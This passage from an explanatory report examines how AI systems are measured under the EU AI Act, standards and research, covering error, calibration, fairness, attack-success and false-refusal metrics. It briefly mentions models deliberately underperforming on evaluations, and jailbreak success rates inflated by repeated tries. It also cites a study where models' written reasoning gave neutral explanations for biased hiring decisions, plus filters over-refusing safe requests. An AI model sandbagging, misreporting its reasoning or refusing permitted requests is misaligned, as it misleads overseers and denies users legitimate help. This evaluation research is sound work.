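- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach that affects people in several member states

The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect causal link as sufficient. This matters for advisory systems because they almost always cause harm through somebody's decision. If a landlord evicts a resident after a wrong refusal, the chatbot's answer may still be an indirect cause. It is less clear whether an eviction is a serious incident, because it would have to involve one of the listed harms.

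Incident reports are poor evidence of how often harm occurs, because five reports in a year could come from a system with a thousand users or a million.

### Dates of application and missing standards

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
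| Articles 60, 61, 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. These duties seem to have little practical effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Also, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

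That exemption could last for years. A company that launches a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without testing it under Article 9. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the rent chatbot, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, but some older systems will remain outside it after that.

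The postponement was largely due to missing harmonised standards. European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request. The standards are supposed to supply technical detail that the Act lacks, such as how to test for accuracy. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In its explanation of the Omnibus proposal, the Commission named the missing standards among the problems that could jeopardise the start of the high-risk rules.

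The European Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months. Parliament and the Council instead set fixed dates, with the full 16-month delay for Annex III. Companies can now plan around a known date, but the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gave itself more time. This seems right about measurement, because the delay leaves Articles 9 and 15 as vague as before. Companies will know what "appropriate" accuracy means only if somebody uses the extra time to work it out.

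The standards bodies were still drafting the AI standards in late November 2026. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The unelected drafters will influence what counts as an adequate test. The finished standards may contain few numerical limits, because a single error rate is unlikely to suit both a lift and a benefits chatbot.

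### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The company behind the chatbot probably did not train the underlying language model. Developers of such general-purpose models have their own duties, which are stricter for models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could affect society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents.

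Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out how to do this, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework that defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and to deciding in advance which tiers they will accept. Their evaluations can include question sets, longer tasks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful.

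The code directly addresses the gap between laboratory tests and real use, saying that signatories should aim for external validity. They should give the model the tools and software it would have in practice, try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. If users will run a model with internet access, an evaluator who tests it without that access will probably underestimate what it can do.

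Signatories also commit to gathering evidence after release. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories should also give independent researchers access to the model for this purpose. The code's deadlines for incident reports resemble those of Article 73, with an additional five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

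Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign. Those who don't must show by other means that they comply. The code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following a code gives no presumption of conformity, as the Omnibus confirms in its preamble. Developers can still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

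### What the ISO/IEC standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI rather than how well any one system performs. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to collect and analyse the results. It must also assign responsibilities, document how it checks systems before release, and monitor them in operation. Auditors can certify an organisation that meets these requirements.

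For the rent chatbot, a certificate would mean that a named person at the company reviews wrongful refusals every quarter, say, and records the results. The rate of wrongful refusals could still be high, or the metric wrong.

Other ISO/IEC documents deal more directly with testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort cases into categories, as the chatbot does when it sorts residents by whether they qualify. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) adapts software testing to AI. One of its techniques is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks that it doesn't. If the chatbot answers yes to a resident's question in fluent English but no when the same facts are given in broken English, at least one of the answers is wrong. The tester can detect this error without knowing the rent rules,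 which is useful when expert caseworkers are scarce.

None of these documents provides the 4% figure, and following them does not automatically satisfy the AI Act. An ISO/IEC standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it in the Official Journal.

### The International Network's practices

Governments are also trying to agree on how to run tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes government bodies from nine countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. On 13 February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes as a preliminary consensus. The list came out of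 a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where NIST's testing centre hosted the members and people from industry and other technical organisations. The centre drew on its own work, including a draft on best practices for automated benchmarks.

The practices concern automated evaluations, in which software gives tasks to a model and usually scores the answers. These laboratory tests are probably the easiest kind of measurement for ten governments to agree on, because two institutes can run the same benchmark on the same model and compare their scores. They can't repeat a field study of a city's residents in the same way. Agreement could make laboratory results more comparable between countries, but it wouldn't make them more representative of real use. The practices are not binding, and they were published alongside open questions, which suggests that the members don't regard the methods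 as settled.

### Binding and voluntary regimes compared

| | Who chooses the metric | Who sets the limit | Field evidence before release | Field evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, before testing | Provider, before testing | Optional | Required |
| AI Act and code, models with systemic risk | Developer, using state-of-the-art methods | Developer, in its own framework | Optional | Incident reports required by law, wider monitoring under the code |
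| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Organisation | Not specifically required | Monitoring required for certification |
| NIST's AI RMF | Organisation | Organisation | Recommended | Recommended |

The International Network's practices have no row because they concern how to run a test and do not regulate release.

The law and the voluntary guidance differ little in the first two columns. Harmonised standards may eventually narrow a provider's choices under the AI Act, but for now a company in Europe has about as much freedom to pick a flattering metric as one in the United States. The Act mostly adds procedural requirements, whereas the AI RMF imposes no legal duties. Under the Act, a company must set its limit before testing, declare its accuracy to the buyer and keep measuring after the sale. Authorities can demand the records, and fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3%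 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

NIST arguably asks for more field evidence before release than the Act does, since its Measure function calls for showing performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. Under the Act, the company could lawfully launch the rent chatbot based on its 2% laboratory figure, and by the time monitoring revealed the true rate, some eligible residents would have given up on their claims.

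Requiring a field test first would have helped these residents. It would suit the health assistant less well, because a field test exposes people to a system not yet shown to be safe, and the harm from wrong medical advice is hard to reverse. A better rule might require providers either to run a field test or to explain in writing why their laboratory evidence is enough. The company would struggle to write that explanation for the chatbot because it never watched a resident use it.

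## Metrics for effectiveness, safety and fairness

Developers who choose their own metrics have many options. NIST keeps a public catalogue of metrics in its online Metrology Center, though it says that listing a metric is not an endorsement. Most metrics for effectiveness, safety and fairness are simple ratios. Some stay about the same when a system moves from the laboratory into use, while others can change a great deal even though the system has not changed.

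### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Many AI systems sort cases into two kinds, such as emergencies and everything else. An evaluator who knows the correct answers can count four results:

- true positives (TP), real emergencies that the system flags
- false negatives (FN), real emergencies that it misses
- false positives (FP), other cases that it flags
- true negatives (TN), other cases that it leaves alone

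The main effectiveness metrics follow from these counts:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real emergencies that the system catches. The health assistant's 2% miss rate was a false negative rate, which is 1 minus sensitivity. The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, and it depends on the base rate *p*:

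positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a developer builds a system that flags possible emergencies in messages to a clinic. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The developer tests it on 10,000 messages, half of which are real emergencies, and the clinic then uses it on another 10,000, of which 1% are real emergencies.

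| | Laboratory | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of emergencies) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other messages | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of other messages) | 250 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

In the laboratory about 95% of alarms are correct, but in the clinic more than five in six are false. A nurse who has to answer them may well start to ignore them. Accuracy is slightly higher in the clinic, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would see no problem. A system that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99%.

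Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the base rate, but they can change for other reasons. If the developer's test emergencies were textbook cases and the clinic's patients describe their symptoms vaguely, sensitivity will probably fall. Before launch, the clinic can use the formula to calculate the effect of a different base rate, but it needs examples of vaguer messages to work out their effect.

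### Calibration

Some systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if events happen as often as the score implies:

P(event, given a score of s) = s

Of all the messages that get a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be emergencies.

Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. In the laboratory example, half of the messages were emergencies, and the odds that an alarm was right were 4,500 to 250, or 18 to 1, so a developer could truthfully label each alarm "95% likely to be an emergency". In the clinic, only 1 message in 100 is an emergency, so the odds that an alarm is right fall to 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. The label would still read 95% unless somebody recalibrated the system.

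A calibrated score can also be useless. If 1% of messages were emergencies and the clinic's system gave every message a score of 1%, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find an emergency. Evaluators therefore also need to check how well the scores separate emergencies from other messages.

Scores are harder to evaluate once a system is in use, because people act on them. If a nurse answers an alarm quickly enough to prevent a heart attack, the alarm may look false because the record shows no heart attack.

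### Outcomes against a baseline

The metrics above compare a system's output with a correct answer. To find out whether the system helps anybody, an evaluator has to compare results with it and without it:

effect = average outcome with the AI system − average outcome without it

An uplift trial measures an AI system's effect by giving it to some people and not to others. The baseline for comparison could be a person working alone, an older program or no help at all.

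In *Man and machine*, a review of AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) separates three questions that evaluators tend to conflate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. A good result on one question does not settle the others.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) investigated the last question in Dane County, Wisconsin. At bail hearings there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores people on their age and criminal history. Their interim data cover about 1,900 cases.

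The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge did not see them, and in about 75% when the judge did. The tool therefore had some influence on the judge, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who went on to miss court or offend, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse, though language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

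This result comes from one county and a simple tool. But Dyevre similarly finds that, across the wider literature, AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An evaluator who tested only the tool's predictions would have missed this, because the effect also depends on how well the judge decided without the tool and how often she followed its advice.

### Failure rates and the rule of three

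The basic safety metric is the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of trials. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows how much this rate depends on the definition of a failure. The researchers collected 9,000 responses from each model to 90 prompts. Under the strictest definition only harmful answers counted as failures, while the broadest also counted gibberish and any failure to refuse. Counting gibberish would add about 6.1 percentage points to the failure rate of one model, GPT-OSS, and almost nothing to that of another, Gemma. Gemma's rate depends more on whether failures to refuse are counted, since they made up 14% of its responses.

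Often the evaluator finds no failures at all. The failure rate is then zero, but only in the test. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit for such cases. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

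(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If a million people each use the system once, the test result is compatible with zero to about 1,000 failures.

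The rule also helps evaluators plan a test. The clinic in the first example needed a miss rate of 0.04%, so its evaluator would have to run about 7,500 emergencies through the health assistant without a miss. To support a limit of one failure in a million, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, points out that the bound applies to each subgroup separately. If only 100 of the 3,000 trials were in limited English, the upper bound for people with limited English would be about 3%.

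The rule rests on four assumptions:

- *The trials are independent.* If the 3,000 trials are 300 prompts repeated ten times each, the real amount of evidence may be closer to 300 trials, with a bound of 1%.
- *The trials are a random sample of real uses.* *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is careful about this. In it, language models turned written descriptions into engineering models, and all 604 cases ended without an error. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases like the ones tested, and says that this does not extend to arbitrary inputs.
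- *The system stays the same.* A new model or a new set of instructions starts the count again.
- *The evaluator notices every failure.* *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, and for how long. If the scoring catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

Adversaries break the second assumption on purpose. They search for prompts that work and share them, rather than sampling prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a system's safeguards, a random test of 3,000 prompts will probably miss it, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. Ordinary users can break the assumption too, for example by asking the rent chatbot about disability payments.

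*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast rare behaviours from a small test. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate it to a much larger number. Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, such as from a thousand queries to a million. This is an improvement on only recording that a test produced no failures, but the forecast is likely to go wrong if real users ask different kinds of question from those in the test.

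### Attack success rates

Red teams usually report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

The name refers to several different quantities. In NIST's catalogue, the security version is the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies, and the privacy version is how often an adversary correctly infers a person's identity or sensitive attributes. A separate entry covers jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

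Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two jailbreak rates may not be comparable either. One reason is the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had compared the best of 392 responses from its own method with a single response from a rival method, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. To measure the effect of repetition alone, they gave Llama 2, an old Meta model, 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak. When they increased the randomness of the model's answers, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods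 in another study had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different scoring system.

The number that matters in use depends on how many attempts, *K*, an attacker can make. *K* is large for someone who can retry all evening, but closer to five if the provider suspends accounts after five suspicious requests.

Errors in scoring also distort the rate. A person or program, here called the grader, decides whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate will on average be:

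reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each system. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for every system tested.

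The problem is worse for a well-defended system. Suppose that the true attack success rate is 0.1%, and that the grader recognises 90% of successes but also wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. The evaluator would report a rate of about 2.1%, nearly all of it from failed attacks counted as successes. This is the same false alarm problem as in the clinic example. The evaluator can correct for it by solving the formula for α, if the grader's error rates are known precisely enough.

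An attack success rate is hard to measure after release because the provider doesn't know how many people tried to attack the system and learns only of the successes that somebody detects.

### Severity and false refusals

A failure rate counts every failure equally. A severity-weighted measure multiplies the number of failures of each type by a weight for how bad that type is, and adds up the results:

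weighted harm = (failures of type 1 × weight 1) + (failures of type 2 × weight 2) + …

The rent chatbot made 40 errors in the welfare office's sample, of which 30 were wrongful refusals and 10 were wrong encouragements to apply. Suppose the software company offers a more cautious version that would make only 10 wrongful refusals but 70 wrong encouragements. Its accuracy would be much worse, with 80 errors in total. But if the office judges a wrongful refusal to be 50 times as bad as a wrong encouragement, which wastes an afternoon on a hopeless application, the weighted harm falls from 1,510 to 570.

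No measurement can establish that the right weight is 50, but the office only needs to decide whether it is above or below 3, the weight at which the two versions come out equal. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as a wasted afternoon should prefer the cautious version. The weight also has to reflect conditions in the field. If residents can easily appeal, a wrongful refusal harms them less, and laboratory tests can't show whether they can.

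Safety metrics need a counterweight, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. NIST's catalogue therefore includes the false refusal rate, the percentage of safe prompts that a model declines to answer, with a separate version for partial refusals. (The rent chatbot's wrongful refusals are different, because the chatbot does answer but gets the answer wrong.)

When harmful requests are rare, false refusals can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of safe ones. In a million requests, it blocks 990 harmful ones and 9,990 safe ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are safe. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, the same filter would block 99 harmful prompts for every safe one.

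The harm from a false refusal depends on the application. A chemistry student can look the answer up in a textbook, but a caller whom the health assistant won't advise may decide to wait and see, which does the same harm as a wrong answer. It makes sense to count false refusals by such an assistant as a failure type with its own weight.

### Fairness metrics

Most fairness metrics compare a ratio from the earlier sections across groups. In the table, a "positive" is a person who actually qualifies, and a flagged person is one the system selects.

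| Metric | What should be equal across groups | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people selected | (TP + FP) / all |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Equalised odds, or error rate balance | True positive rate and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) |

Calibration within groups is the equivalent for scores. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should be positives in every group.

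Evaluators rarely expect exact equality. For demographic parity, NIST's catalogue lists the "four-fifths rule" as a common threshold, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The rent chatbot's gap between residents with fluent and limited English was a failure of equal opportunity, because eligible residents in one group were less likely to be told that they qualified.

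### Why the fairness metrics conflict

Suppose a system has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the people in group A qualify, and a fifth of the people in group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify | 500 | 200 |
| Selected and qualify | 400 | 160 |
| Selected but do not qualify | 50 | 80 |
| Share selected | 45% | 24% |
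| Positive predictive value | 89% | 67% |

The system meets equalised odds exactly. It fails predictive parity, because a selected person from group B is much less likely to be qualified than one from group A. It also fails demographic parity, because it selects 24% of group B and 45% of group A.

A better system would not necessarily remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that ties the metrics together within any group, where PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate:

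FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives. In the example, raising group B's PPV to 89% while keeping its true positive rate at 80% would require a false positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 10% in group A. The system would then satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that these two criteria are compatible but result in a gap in false positive rates.

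Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both sides were right, which was possible because the base rates differed. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, the equation would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

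Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for actual positives in both groups, and the same for actual negatives. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If positives score *x* on average and negatives score *y*, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). When *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, so that every positive scores 100% and every negative scores zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base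 rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. They note that the result also applies to human decision-makers.

The conflict disappears in a laboratory test that uses equal numbers of positives and negatives from each group, because the base rates are then equal. In the example, both groups would have had a predictive value of 89% in such a test, and the gap of 22 percentage points would have appeared only in the field.

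Someone therefore has to choose a fairness metric, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests basing the choice on how the decision affects people. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most, because the harm comes from being missed. In detention decisions, a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a calibrated score. By this reasoning, equal opportunity is the right metric for the rent chatbot.

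A score can have equal error rates and still be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how making a risk score's predictions steadily worse for black defendants eventually makes their false positive rate equal to that of white defendants. This happens when the score is barely better than chance for black defendants, so those it would detain are unlucky rather than the riskiest. A developer could therefore pass a test of equal false positive rates by making predictions worse, without making anyone better off.

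### Language models in realistic use

Evaluators of language models often avoid the problem of base rates by testing on matched pairs. For example, they give the model the same CV twice, changing only the name, and compare how often it recommends an interview. Since the CVs are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the name.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple hiring tests. The models showed little bias when the prompt told them not to discriminate. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, even though the prompt still told the models not to discriminate. The models consistently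 favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

Removing the names didn't solve the problem. When an anonymous CV mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically black institutions, models could infer the candidate's race and treat the CV differently. Their written reasoning gave neutral explanations for the biased decisions, so a reviewer reading it would have found nothing wrong. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal representations of race and gender, which kept the differences below 2.5%. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, and the numbers for current models may well be different. The design is still useful because it shows that an employer should test with its own prompt, not a generic one.

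*Bias in Language Models* (2024) similarly found that results from "trick tests", contrived scenarios meant to provoke bias, did not carry over to tests based on realistic writing tasks. For longer texts, the model that did best on the trick tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased.

Language models often do work that doesn't involve selecting or rejecting people, so the metrics in the table don't apply directly. Researchers instead compare the content and tone of answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), models answered career questions equally often regardless of the user's stated identity, but the answers varied in warmth and hedging. Measuring only refusal rates would not have revealed these differences. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's,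 though some groups were small and the paper describes its comparisons between groups as exploratory. It is also unclear which group such a difference harms, because agreement may please the user but can be harmful if the belief is a delusion.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) audited a model for screening job applicants, using 572 matched English CVs and 11 job descriptions. It warns that the results do not certify any model as fair for hiring, and recommends that employers run audits with data from real applicants.

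### Missing outcomes in field data

Even in an audit with real applicants, nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done in the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a lender's AI system approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 360 of those approved repay. A positive here is someone who would repay. The other 600 applicants never got a loan, so anywhere from 0 to 600 of them might have repaid one.

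| Metric | What the lender can establish |
|---|---|
| Share approved | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% |
| Base rate of people who would repay | Between 36% and 96% |
| Sensitivity | Between 37.5% and 100% |
| Specificity | Between 0% and 94% |

The lender knows how good its approvals are but knows almost nothing about its rejections. A laboratory test with a full set of correct answers would give exact values for all five figures.

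In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved someone the AI system would have rejected, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but when the officer had rejected someone the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

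The same gap exists in many fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in medical diagnosis, child welfare, hiring, tax and financial auditing, and content moderation. A hospital, for example, confirms a diagnosis only for patients whom a doctor sent for a test. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that courts' past bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

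Some missing answers are easier to recover than others. The welfare office could check its chatbot's refusals against residents' documents, but there is no record of whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

Using only the approved cases can be badly misleading. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a constructed example in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. Its data then contain only successes, and retraining on them pushes the model's rule to the most extreme value allowed. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) instead estimates the missing outcomes from approved people with similar records, but it explains that without further assumptions the data cannot determine a model's average error or any fairness metric that depends on outcomes. The estimates will be wrong if loan officers rejected people for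 reasons they never recorded, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that a randomised trial can measure the *difference* in errors between people working with and without an AI system, even though it can't measure the errors of either. Suppose that loan officers handle 1,000 randomly assigned applicants alone and another 1,000 with an AI adviser. Alone, they approve 600 people, of whom 540 repay. With the adviser, they approve 650, of whom 588 repay. Random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of applicants who would repay. With the adviser, 48 more of them got loans, so about 48 fewer were wrongly turned away. Two more borrowers defaulted, 62 instead of 60. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many applicants would have repaid, although a real trial would have to allow for chance differences between the groups.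 It does require that the adviser affects repayment only through the officer's decision, so the officers shouldn't tell applicants what it recommended.

The trial is less conclusive about letting the AI system decide alone. If it would approve 100 people whom the officers rejected, those loans might all default or all be repaid, so an evaluator can only calculate the results for both extremes. D'Amour explains that combining the outcomes from both halves of the trial narrows this range, but reducing it to a single value requires further assumptions.

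A lender doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so it can calculate only some fairness metrics. It can compare approval rates across groups and how often approved borrowers repay. It can't compare how often it rejects people who would have repaid, which is the comparison equal opportunity requires. Approved borrowers in two groups might both repay 90% of the time while the lender rejects twice as many applicants who would have repaid from one group as from the other, and its repayment records wouldn't show the difference.

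## When a laboratory result is evidence about real use

In a laboratory test, unlike in the lender's records, the evaluator knows the right answer to every case. The difficulty is knowing whether the result will hold anywhere else. Anyone who moves from "the system scored well in the test" to "it will do well in use" relies on four premises:

1. The metric captures the construct.
2. The test items represent the tasks of use.
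3. Users and surroundings do not alter the result.
4. The system behaves the same when tested.

The rent chatbot wrongly refused 2% of eligible people in the laboratory and 6% in the field, so at least one of the four premises was probably false in its case. Even an evaluator who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. A false premise can make the laboratory result look either better or worse than real use, and two errors can cancel out.

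In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from NIST's testing centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question how well tests before release predict performance and risk afterwards. For now, evaluators have to check the premises for each test.

### The metric captures the construct

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for properties that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies several kinds of validity to language-model benchmarks. The last column of this table adds a check that the welfare office could make.

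| Kind of validity | Question | Check on the rent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of the property? | Caseworkers read the test cases |
| Content | Does it cover every important aspect? | Someone compares the cases with the full list of rent rules |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other tests of the same property? | A second team writes its own cases |
| Discriminant | Is the score unrelated to tests of different properties? | The score should not just follow skill at spelling or arithmetic |
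| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted measure? | Senior caseworkers decide the same cases |
| Ecological | Do the test conditions resemble real ones? | Observers watch residents use the chatbot |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast later performance? | The office compares it with the error rate three months after launch |

A test can do well on some of these and badly on others. Exam questions about rent law might look convincing to caseworkers, but a chatbot could answer them all correctly and still misjudge a resident's case.

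Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
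| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as the one for "harmlessness". Some benchmarks also measured things they weren't meant to. About a fifth required answers in a set format, so a model could lose marks for formatting on a test meant to measure reasoning.

These figures don't show that most benchmarks are invalid, because a developer may have built a good test and said nothing about its validity, and two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Validity also depends on what people claim a test shows. Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a test that measures accuracy at answering maths problems, while its users make claims about "mathematical reasoning". A developer can often make the premise true by claiming less. But a narrower claim about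 1,000 written cases is of little use to a county that is buying a rent chatbot and wants to know about its residents.

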